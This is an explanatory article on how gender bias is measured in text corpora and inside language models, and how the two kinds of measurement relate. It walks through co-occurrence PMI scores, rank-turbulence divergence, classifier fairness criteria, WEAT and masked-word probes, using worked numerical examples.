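# Gender bias measured in training text and in language models: how the two relate

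## What gender bias in text and in language models means

Gender bias in language technology is a systematic difference in how texts, or computer systems trained on texts, treat people of different genders. Researchers measure it in two main ways. Corpus-level measures use only a body of text (a corpus), for example by counting how often "nurse" appears near "she" and how often near "he". Model-level measures use a trained language model, a program that has learned from a very large corpus to predict words. They examine the numbers the model uses to represent words or the probabilities it assigns to them.

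A language model learns from text, so one would expect gender bias measured in the model to match gender bias measured in its training text. Whether they match matters most to someone trying to repair a system. For example, word counts might show that a hospital's notes describe women and men differently. If a test of the model trained on those notes doesn't show the same difference, the person repairing it has to decide which result to act on.

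### From general text to a diagnosis

A classifier is a program that takes in a text and returns a label. For example, it might read the notes on a hospital patient and predict whether the patient has coronary artery disease. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) built classifiers of this kind from intensive-care notes in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*. In a simplified version of their set-up, the builders start with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 after training it on general text such as Wikipedia. That general text is the pretraining corpus. The builders then train BERT further on patient notes, each labelled with whether the patient had the disease. The labelled notes are the task corpus, and the further training, which produces the classifier, is called fine-tuning.

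During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts words in text. BERT and its relative RoBERTa learn by masked prediction, in which the training program hides some of the words in a sentence and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. GPT models learn by next-word prediction, using only the preceding words. With both methods, researchers can see the probability the model assigns to each possible word. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, gave 16 models the opening "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of "a man", "a woman", "transgender" and several other continuations.

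The model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the basic version of BERT) that gives the word's position in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. Older systems such as word2vec store one embedding per word, so "cervical" has the same position whether a medical note concerns a neck or a cervix. BERT computes a new embedding for each occurrence from the surrounding words, so "cervical" gets different embeddings in "cervical spine" and "cervical cancer". This helps the model process notes but makes bias harder to measure, because a word no longer has a single position. Minot and colleagues avoided this problem by giving BERT each word on its own.

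Fine-tuning adds a small final layer that turns the model's last set of numbers into a yes or a no, and then adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the labelled notes. These adjustments can overwrite some of what the model learned in pretraining, so the results of testing BERT before fine-tuning may not hold for the finished classifier.

Many newer systems don't use fine-tuning. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that people often use a large model as it comes, steering it with written instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Such a system has no task corpus in the ordinary sense. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports results under prompting that contrast with those from fine-tuned models, so findings about one approach may not hold for the other.

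### Where to measure, and against what

Researchers can measure gender bias at four points in the hospital's system. They can count words in Wikipedia before any model exists, and test BERT itself once pretraining ends. They can also count words in the patient notes, to see for instance whether "anxious" appears more often in notes about women. Finally, they can run the finished classifier on new notes and compare its mistakes for women with its mistakes for men. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, laid out the same sequence for a system that guesses people's occupations from their online biographies.

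"The corpus" is therefore ambiguous, and what a comparison between "the corpus" and "the model" tests depends on which corpus is meant. Comparing Wikipedia with BERT tests whether training carried a pattern from the text into the model. Comparing the patient notes with BERT does not, because BERT as downloaded has never processed the notes. If the notes and BERT disagree, the reason may be that hospital prose differs from encyclopedia prose, and neither measure need be at fault. If they agree, they could still match without either having influenced the other. Steed and colleagues suggest that the same cultural habits about which pronouns go with which jobs run through both their pretraining corpus and their biographies. If BERT is fine-tuned on the notes, comparing the two does test learning, though the effects of pretraining are mixed in.

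Even a measure of bias in a model depends on text, because researchers have to give the model some input. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a measure that correlated strongly with classifier behaviour when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but showed no correlation when they computed the measure on a different dataset (r² = 0.025).

The baseline is a set of figures about the world outside the system, such as the share of women among surgeons or the rate of a disease in each sex. Researchers who study occupations often take their baseline from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Without a baseline, researchers can use counts to show that a word is associated with women, but not whether the association is stronger than the facts would lead them to expect.

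### Unequal errors: a worked example

Suppose the hospital tries its classifier on notes about 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with these (invented) results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 60 | 160 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 90 | 80 |

The true-positive rate, the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier correctly flags, is 60% for women and 80% for men. This difference of 20 percentage points is a classifier gap, meaning a difference in a classifier's errors or predictions between women and men. Some authors, including Steed and colleagues, use the ratio instead, which here would be 0.75. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the condition of equal true-positive rates "equal opportunity".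 Their stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal false-positive rates. The invented classifier meets that added requirement, since it wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups. But its precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 40% for women and 67% for men.

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group, regardless of how many in each group are sick. The classifier flags 15% of women and 24% of men, a gap of 9 points. A perfect classifier, which would flag every sick patient and nobody else, would flag 10% of women and 20% of men. Its gap would be 10 points, so it would do worse by this standard. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and add that parity also allows careful decisions about one group and careless ones about the other, as long as the percentages match. Parity seems like the wrong target when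 a disease is more common in one sex.

The true-positive rate also has a weakness, because it treats the recorded label as the truth. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with crime prediction in *Counterfactual Fairness*. An analyst who uses arrests as the label for crime will reproduce the effect of heavier policing in some neighbourhoods, and equalizing true-positive rates will not correct it. The hospital could have the same problem. If doctors missed the disease in some women, the records list those women as healthy, and a classifier's true-positive rate does not fall when it misses them too.

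Kusner and colleagues proposed a fairness standard for individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group, with everything that follows from group membership changed accordingly. Checking this requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how variables influence each other. One first infers the person's unobserved background factors from the available facts, then changes the group and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

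Replacing "she" with "he" in a patient note is much cruder. The edited note may still mention a hysterectomy, and it cannot show what the doctor would have written about a man with the same complaint. The standard is also awkward for medicine because, by Kusner and colleagues' reasoning, even a perfect prediction fails if group membership is a cause of the outcome. They had loan defaults in mind, but a correct diagnosis of a disease that sex partly causes would also fail.

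Hiding gender from the classifier, known as fairness through unawareness, is not enough to rule out gender bias, because other words can reveal gender. For example, "husband" in a note is a proxy, a word that suggests the patient's gender without stating it.

One more number recurs in this literature, and it measures accuracy, not fairness. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

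MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 on average for one that tosses a coin, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over plain accuracy when one label is much more common than the other. In the hospital example, the classifier labels 87.5% of patients correctly, but calling everybody healthy would be correct for 85%. The classifier's MCC is 0.57, while the call-everybody-healthy rule scores 0 under the convention Chicco and Jurman adopt. A single MCC for all patients can still hide a gap between groups. Computed separately, the classifier's MCC is 0.42 for women and 0.66 for men.

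### Association, departure from a baseline, harm

"Bias" can mean any of three things. The simplest is a statistical association, where a word or prediction is linked with women more than with men. For example, "hypothyroidism" is associated with women in the notes that Minot and colleagues studied. The condition is also more common in women, so the association alone does not indicate a problem, and removing the word might deprive a classifier of useful information.

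Saying that a text or model departs from a baseline is a stronger claim, since it must then differ from the world, as text often does. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) describes "reporting bias", meaning that how often people write about a situation need not match how often it occurs. But a text or model that matches the world can still be unfair. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reports that when classifiers predicted people's occupations, the gaps in true-positive rates between women and men correlated with the existing gender imbalances in those occupations. An employer who relied on such a classifier could make the imbalances worse.

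In the third sense, a system is biased if it harms people. Scholars distinguish allocational harms, in which a system distributes jobs, credit or treatment unfairly, from representational harms, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognize that the group exists. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language systems and found many of them vague about which behaviour harms whom. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

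Researchers disagree about whether a bias found only inside a model is harmful. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) argues that, without evidence from a concrete task, such a bias is harmful only in theory. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, whether or not they affect a later decision such as hiring or lending. The answer probably depends on what the system shows people. A doctor using a hospital's classifier sees only a yes or a no, so a skewed embedding matters to the patient only if it changes that answer. A search engine or chatbot, however, can show the stereotype itself to the user.

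### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Much of the literature divides bias measures into intrinsic and extrinsic. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call a measure intrinsic if it applies directly to word embeddings, and extrinsic if it compares how well an application performs for different groups, as a classifier gap does. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) also counts measures of the probabilities a model gives to words as intrinsic. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes intrinsic bias as arising from the pretraining corpus, independently of any particular task.

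The meaning of "intrinsic" has changed over the years, as Lum and colleagues recount. With word2vec, it referred only to the geometry of the embeddings. Once larger models arrived, it also covered word probabilities. Some researchers later counted any test run before fine-tuning as intrinsic, even one that poses questions and scores the answers. Lum and colleagues doubt that a sharp line still exists between intrinsic tests and tasks. For example, one can read from a model the probability that "he" follows "accountant is", or one can have the model complete the sentence thousands of times and count. Only the second method looks like a task, but its result converges on the same number.

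Minot and colleagues use "intrinsic" in another, broader sense, applying it to both their embedding scores and their counts of words in patient notes. Readers who take "intrinsic" to mean "inside the model" will miss that the study compares a corpus-level measure with a model-level one.

### Women and men only

Nearly all of this work treats gender as binary. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language systems, more than 93% of which did so. Stańczak and Augenstein, who reviewed 304 papers, list this first among the field's limitations. They use "sex" for physical characteristics and "gender" for a person's identity, its expression, and how others perceive it. Datasets seldom record all of this information. Steed and colleagues had no self-reported gender for the people in the biographies they studied, so they used the pronouns in the text.

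Because of this omission, a measure that only compares women with men cannot detect errors that affect nonbinary patients, and a word list built from "he" and "she" gives no score to "genderqueer". Hafner and colleagues tested 16 models on terms that such lists leave out. Some of the models linked random non-human nouns to sex characteristics more strongly than they linked words such as "nonbinary" and "two-spirit", and most associated terms for transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness. Hafner and colleagues warn of misdiagnosis if a medical system infers a patient's anatomy from gender words. A transgender man may have a cervix, and a classifier that has learned to rule out cervical disease whenever a note contains "he" could miss the disease in him without visibly changing the average result for men. Minot and colleagues acknowledge that the available data kept them from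 developing methods for anyone outside the two categories.

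## How gender bias is measured in a body of text

The simplest way to measure gender bias in a body of text is to count gendered words. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, found more male than female words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and a more even balance in a set of Wikipedia articles. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, counted gendered nouns and pronouns in the 2.1 million instructions and answers that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune its OLMo 3 model, and found a 7.7% surplus of female words.

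Totals like these show how often a corpus mentions women and men, but not which words appear near those mentions. A corpus could mention both equally often even if every "she" appeared beside "nurse" and every "he" beside "surgeon".

### Words near gendered words

Researchers find those links by counting co-occurrences. They make one list of female words and one of male words, choose a window (say, ten words on either side), and count how often every other word appears within that window of a female word and how often within that window of a male word. They usually leave out stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".

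Raw counts mislead if the corpus has more text about one gender. Here are some invented counts for "nurse":

| | Near female words | Near male words |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 40 | 20 |
| All other words | 99,960 | 199,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 200,000 |

"Nurse" appears twice as often near female words. But there is also twice as much text near male words, so "nurse" makes up 0.04% of the words near female words and 0.01% of those near male words. The ratio is therefore four, not two. Bordia and Bowman score each word by the logarithm of this ratio:

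score(w) = log [P(w | female) / P(w | male)]

P(w | female) is the probability that a word picked at random from the text near female words is w. With natural logarithms, "nurse" scores log 4, or 1.39. A word four times as common near male words scores −1.39, and a word equally common near both scores 0.

Bordia and Bowman's printed formula for P(w | female) includes an extra division by the share of female words in the whole corpus, and the formula for P(w | male) does the same with male words. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the words keep their order, but a score of zero no longer means "no difference". If a corpus had twice as many male words as female ones, a word equally common near both would score log 2, or 0.69, and would look female.

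### PMI and the margin of error

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, arrive at the same ratio by way of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a list of female words A and a word C,

PMI(A, C) = log [p(A, C) / (p(A) × p(C))]

Here p(A, C) is the probability that C and a word from A occur in the same window, and p(A) and p(C) are the probabilities of each occurring at all. If A and C were unrelated, p(A, C) would equal p(A) × p(C), and the PMI would be log 1, which is 0. Since p(A, C) / p(A) is the probability of finding C given that a female word is nearby, written p(C | A), the formula becomes

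PMI(A, C) = log [p(C | A) / p(C)]

The bias score is the PMI of C with the female list A minus its PMI with the male list B. The term p(C) appears in both and cancels:

PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log [p(C | A) / p(C | B)]

Valentini and colleagues computed this score on the English Wikipedia of August 2014, with eight words in each list and a window of ten. "Nurse" scored about 1.316, which means it was about 3.7 times (e^1.316) as likely to appear near female words as near male ones.

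They also showed how to attach a margin of error. Almost none of the words near "she" are "nurse", so it makes little difference whether one divides the 40 by all the words near female words (100,000) or only by the words other than "nurse" (99,960). Dividing by the second number gives the odds, and the ratio of the female odds to the male odds is the odds ratio. In the invented table the odds ratio is 4.001, against 4 for the ratio of probabilities. Statisticians have a standard formula for the standard error (SE) of the logarithm of an odds ratio, which uses the four counts in the table:

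SE = √(1/40 + 1/20 + 1/99,960 + 1/199,980) ≈ 0.27

The last two terms barely matter. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it runs from 0.85 to 1.92. This means "nurse" is between 2.3 and 6.8 times as likely to appear near female words as near male words. The interval excludes 0, so the association is statistically significant at the 5% level.

With a tenth as much text, "nurse" might appear 4 times near female words and twice near male words. The score would still be 1.39, but the interval would run from −0.31 to 3.08. The data would be compatible with no bias, or even with a slight association with men.

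These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats each co-occurrence as an independent observation and words in real text cluster. One long article about a nurse might contain "nurse" near "she" thirty times, and a single "nurse" with both "she" and "her" nearby may count twice. Testing many words also produces false positives, since about one unbiased word in twenty will look significant at the 5% level. Valentini and colleagues adjust their results for the number of words they test.

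The interval also covers only chance variation in the counts, not the choice of words for the lists. Researchers who use embeddings often run a permutation test instead, which repeatedly shuffles words between the female and male lists and checks how often a shuffled score is as large as the real one. That test needs several words in each list, whereas the odds-ratio test works with just "she" and "he".

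A word that never appears near any word on one of the lists has no score, because calculating it would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. The 2023 version of the paper, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, solves this by adding a small number to every count.

Researchers can also use word scores to rate whole sentences. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, computed the PMI difference for "she" and "he" over the Pile, a large public pretraining corpus. They treated scores between −0.263 and 0.263 as close to neutral. This range contains common words such as "time" and "work", with "dormitory" and "baths" near the female end and "decision" and "motivational" near the male end. They gave each sentence the score of its most strongly gendered word, in either direction. With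 an average, a dozen neutral words could have offset one stereotyped word. When they set the limit at 0.65, only about a quarter of the sentences in WinoBias, a test set about occupational stereotypes, counted as free of gendered language.

### Texts about women and texts about men

A second design uses whole documents instead of windows. Researchers sort the documents by the gender of the person each one is about, then compare the vocabulary of the two groups. They need another source for each person's gender, such as a patient's record.

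*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) measures gender bias in German text generated by language models. The team prompted eight models to describe people, indicating each person's gender by a name, a family relation or a job title. They then computed a log ratio for each word, comparing its use in the texts about women with its use in the texts about men. Words about football were more common in the texts about men, and words about art and fashion were more common in the texts about women. Because German job titles usually have different male and female forms, the team first removed the gendered endings, though not always successfully. Some names also led the models to mention famous people who share them, which distorted the scores for reasons unrelated to gender.

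Minot and colleagues, in their study of patient notes, compared notes about women with notes about men using rank-turbulence divergence (RTD). Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020), in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence*, designed this measure for comparing any two ranked lists, from baby names to tree species. It uses each word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, instead of its frequency. One of their reasons is that a sample of text gives poor estimates of how frequent rare words are. The formula is

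RTD = (1/N) × Σ [(α + 1)/α] × |1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α + 1))

The sum has one term for each word in either group of texts, so the analyst can list the words that contribute most to the difference. Here r₁ and r₂ are the word's ranks in the two groups, N is a normalising constant, and α is a number that the analyst chooses. The vertical bars make every contribution positive, so the analyst has to compare the ranks to see which group uses a word more.

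The parameter α controls how much weight common words get compared with rare ones. Take two words whose ranks both differ by a factor of 100. The first ranks 10th in notes about women and 1,000th in notes about men, and the second ranks 10,000th and 1,000,000th. At α = 1/3, (α + 1)/α is 4 and the outer exponent is 3/4. Leaving out N, the contributions are:

- First word: 4 × (0.464 − 0.100)^(3/4) ≈ 1.88
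- Second word: 4 × (0.0464 − 0.0100)^(3/4) ≈ 0.33

The common word contributes between five and six times as much as the rare one. Other values of α give very different results:

| α | Ranks 10 and 1,000 | Ranks 10,000 and 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 1/3 | 1.88 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Approaching infinity | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

When the parameter is near zero, only the ratio between the two ranks matters, so rare words can fill the top of the list. At high values, very common words such as "the" and "is" dominate the list.

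Dodds and colleagues chose α = 1/3 by eye, because it produced a list with both common and rare words. They compared tweets from the day after the 2016 US presidential election with tweets from 13 August 2017, the second day of the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville. "Trump" fell from rank 11 to rank 60, while "Charlottesville" rose from 67,220 to 113. At α = 1/3, these changes contribute almost the same amount, 1.17 and 1.12 before normalising, and the two words head the list. Because no rule fixes α, two analysts could publish different lists of the "most gendered" words from the same hospital notes.

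Dodds and colleagues set N to the value the sum would have if the two groups of texts had no words in common. Dividing by N puts the RTD on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for no shared words. Minot and colleagues print the formula without N. Omitting N doesn't change which words contribute most, since it divides every contribution equally, but it makes totals from corpora of different sizes hard to compare.

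A word that appears in only one group is still ranked in the other, tied for last with every other word missing from that group. Unlike the PMI score, RTD's formula has no standard error, so a rare word may rank high on the list by chance. *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes software for computing and plotting RTD in Matlab, JavaScript and Python.

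### The same word under both designs

The two designs can assign the same word to opposite genders. Suppose a note about a female patient contains the sentence "The patient's son, a surgeon, said he found her on the floor." The methods would count "surgeon" as follows:

| Method | Female count | Male count |
|---|---|---|
| Three words either side, lists including "son" | 0 | 2 ("son", "he") |
| Ten words either side, same lists | 1 ("her") | 2 ("son", "he") |
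| Ten words either side, "she" and "he" only | 0 | 1 ("he") |
| Whole notes, sorted by patient | 1 | 0 |

A window picks up the words near any mention of a woman or man, including relatives and staff. Sorting notes by the patient's gender picks up every word in a woman's notes, whoever it describes, so "husband" can come out as a female word in hospital notes. Sorting by patient is the better way to find out whether doctors write differently about female patients. Windows are closer to word prediction, the task language models learn from.

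### Choosing a window and a word list

Small windows mostly capture words that directly describe a person, while large ones capture the topic of the passage. Bordia and Bowman tried several sizes between 5 and 15 and chose 10 words on either side. They also tried an unlimited window in which each extra word of distance reduces a word's weight by 5%. They point out that without this weighting, "doctor" and "nurse" would co-occur equally often with female and male words, and both would have a bias score of zero.

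The choice of window made a large difference in some corpora. In the Penn Treebank, word scores, ignoring their sign, averaged 0.83 with the fixed window and 3.81 with the unlimited one. In a sample of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, they averaged 0.72 and 0.77. Average scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same window.

The choice of gendered words also affects the measurement. The female list that Valentini and colleagues used includes "daughter" and "sister" but not "mother" or "wife". Adding "mother" would probably raise the female scores of words about childcare, which might suit a study of how texts portray families but could distort a study of occupations. Belem and colleagues avoided this problem by using only "she" and "he", but that method misses women whom the text identifies only by name or as "the mother".

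Researchers also choose which other words to score. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked at 62 kinds of urban space, such as kitchens and garages, in C4, a large corpus of web text. They drew 100,000 documents for each kind and adjusted for how common words for women and men are overall. Words for women appeared disproportionately with private spaces, and words for men with public or stereotypically masculine ones.

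Word lists made for English don't transfer directly to languages with grammatical gender. Grasso, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) extended English measures to Wikipedia in eight other languages, some of which have separate masculine and feminine words for the same profession. Gnadt and colleagues explain that in German, "die Person" is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender, and a masculine job title can refer to someone of any gender. The number of feminine nouns in a German text would therefore be a poor measure of how often it mentions women.

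### Letting a classifier decide the gender

Word lists can miss a character's gender entirely. Gadhia and colleagues had versions of OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender the prompt specified. Of these stories, 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so counting pronouns would not have revealed the worker's gender.

The alternative is to classify each passage with a language model. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to corpora in gendered languages. Gadhia and colleagues used it on the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data. They found every example that mentioned one of 15 occupations, then labeled the gender associated with the mention using a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another.

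Most of the 15 occupations came out as mainly male, even though the same corpus has a 7.7% surplus of female words. Both results could be correct if women appear mostly in passages that don't mention these jobs. Alternatively, the classifier may label a passage about a mechanic as male when nothing in it indicates the person's gender, because of associations learned from its own training text. The result would then partly reflect the classifier's stereotypes, not just the corpus.

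Labels can be checked against known answers. Gadhia and colleagues used a different classifier for their stories, where the prompt had stated the gender. It gave the correct gender 90.5% of the time, the opposite one 5.5% of the time and none 4% of the time. Gnadt and colleagues combined a count of gendered words with a language model's label, and marked a text "unknown" when the two differed. Two of the researchers then labelled 240 texts by hand. The combined method was right for 95% of texts overall, but for only 77% of those it labelled "unknown".

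The direction of errors in labelling people's gender matters more than the overall error rate. Random errors make women and men look more alike than they are, while errors that follow stereotypes, such as labelling a female mechanic as a man, make the corpus look more stereotyped than it is.

### What counts miss

A co-occurrence count ignores grammar. In "The surgeon told the nurse that she would operate", "she" is probably the surgeon, but the sentence adds one female co-occurrence to both "surgeon" and "nurse". The count also ignores negation, so "She was not aggressive" links "aggressive" with women as strongly as "She was aggressive" does. It ignores tone too, so "They laughed at the idea that she could be an engineer" counts as evidence that the corpus associates women with engineering.

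Counts also treat synonyms as unrelated words, which is a problem especially when one of them is rare. In Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues found a statistically significant bias for "nurture" but not for its rarer synonym "nourish". Testing only "nourish" would not have shown whether the word was neutral or too rare to measure. They recommend counting all the relevant synonyms and forms of a word together.

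Simple counts capture only direct, or first-order, associations, where two words appear near each other. Suppose "midwife" never appears near "she" in a small corpus, but both words appear near "pregnant". A direct count would show no association between "midwife" and "she", but an embedding can capture their indirect, or second-order, association.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should include indirect associations. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, argue that direct associations reflect bias in a corpus more accurately. To smooth out gaps in the data for rare words, they estimate these associations from embeddings instead of using raw counts.

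Valentini and colleagues prefer direct counts because anyone can trace a score back to the text. In a corpus of film and television subtitles, "evil" scored as male by PMI but as female by an embedding measure. A reader can check the PMI result by looking up the lines where "evil" appears near "he" or "she". The embedding result is much harder to trace because it also depends on "evil" sharing neighbours with other words throughout the corpus. The two kinds of score tracked real-world figures, such as the share of women in each occupation, about equally well. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) reports that PMI scores, unlike embedding scores, show no clear dependence on how common a word is.

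## How gender bias is measured inside a language model

Model-level measures use the trained model rather than its training text. Companies often don't release that text, and even when they do, counting its words cannot show what the model learned from it.

### A gender direction

The usual way to compare two embeddings is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

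Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, which represent each word as 300 numbers. They subtracted the embedding of "he" from that of "she" to get a direction running from male to female, then measured how far each occupation lay along it. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest towards "he". The positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was.

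A single pair of words gives an unreliable direction, because words have other uses. People "man the station" and "grandfather" a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences between ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son", and used principal component analysis to find the one direction that best accounts for all ten. They called this the gender direction, g, and defined the bias of a whole set of embeddings as

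DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

N is a list of words that ought to be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and c sets the strictness. At c = 1, the formula gives the average absolute value of the cosines. As c approaches 0, even a tiny overlap with g counts as full bias.

For 327 occupations, DirectBias at c = 1 was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as confirmation that many of these words have a substantial gender component. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since randomly oriented vectors in a 300-dimensional space would average about 0.046. Taking absolute values also hides the direction of the bias, so an average of 0.08 could mean that all the jobs lean male or that half lean each way.

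The same geometry can reveal indirect associations. "Receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of these words is gendered by definition. To measure how much gender contributed, the team removed the gender direction from the embeddings of "receptionist" and "softball". The similarity between the two embeddings fell by 67%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues argued that embeddings are better than counts for measuring gender bias. Writers mention what is unusual, so "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", and a count of such phrases would make nursing look male. That objection applies less to counts over a wider window. In the Wikipedia counts described above, "nurse" was clearly associated with women, presumably because a ten-word window includes many pronouns as well as the occasional "male".

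### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words such as "female" and "family".

WEAT begins with a score for each word w, based on a cluster of female words A and a cluster of male words B:

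s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

Researchers often use this score on its own to rate individual words. WEAT goes on to compare two lists of target words, X and Y, by calculating an effect size:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "she" at (0, 1) and "he" at (1, 0). Four occupations might have these invented positions:

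| Word | Embedding | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| librarian | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| surgeon | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

With "nurse" and "librarian" as X and the other two as Y, the average scores are 0.44 and −0.44. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.501, so d is 0.88 / 0.501, or 1.76, out of a maximum of 2.

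Here, the permutation test described earlier shuffles the four occupations between X and Y. There are six ways to split them into two pairs, and only the original split gives a difference as large as 0.88, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. Relative to career words, female names were closer to family words than male names were, with an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001. Psychologists had found an effect size of 0.72 for the same association in 38,797 people, but the two effect sizes aren't comparable because the psychologists' figure describes variation among people and the WEAT figure describes variation among words. In a related test, the gender scores of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations. Some of what these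 tests detect therefore accurately reflects the labour market.

The effect size doesn't measure whether the words lean male or female overall. If every s in the table fell by 0.5, three of the four occupations would lean male, but d would still be 1.76, because WEAT measures only the difference between the lists. In *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) recommend measuring this overall lean ("skew") separately from the contrast between groups of words ("stereotype").

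### Why cosines are hard to read in BERT

In models such as BERT, most embeddings share a large common component, so they point in roughly the same direction. Giving every word in the example a third coordinate of 3 reproduces this effect. "She" becomes (0, 1, 3) and "nurse" becomes (0.28, 0.96, 3). The cosine of "nurse" is now 0.996 with "she" and 0.928 with "he", so someone who saw only the second number would conclude that "nurse" and "he" are nearly synonyms.

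The difference between the two cosines has shrunk from 0.68 to 0.068. The other three scores and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so d stays at 1.76. WEAT thus corrects for the common component but loses the scale of the differences. A model with tiny gender differences can get the same score as a model with large ones, and Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT results from different embeddings are not comparable.

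BERT has no fixed embedding for a word, so researchers have to choose a sentence to put it in. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) uses bland sentences such as "This is a nurse" and applies the WEAT formula to the resulting embeddings. Researchers also have to choose which embedding to take from the model. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) lists several options they have used. SEAT uses the embedding of a special marker that BERT places at the start of each text. Other researchers have used the embedding of the word being tested, or averaged over the model's first few layers. These choices can lead to very different results.

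### Filling in a blank

Instead of interpreting BERT's geometry, one can ask it to do what it learned to do, which is to predict hidden words. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did this with short template sentences. To test "programmer", they proceed as follows:

1. Give BERT "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank.
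2. Hide "programmer" as well, and record the probability of "he" in the first blank of "___ is a ___". This is the prior, the model's general tendency to put "he" there.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Repeat with "she", and subtract one result from the other.

Suppose the probabilities for "programmer" are 0.6 for "he" and 0.1 for "she", and the priors are 0.4 and 0.2. Then the score is

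log(0.6 / 0.4) − log(0.1 / 0.2) = 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10

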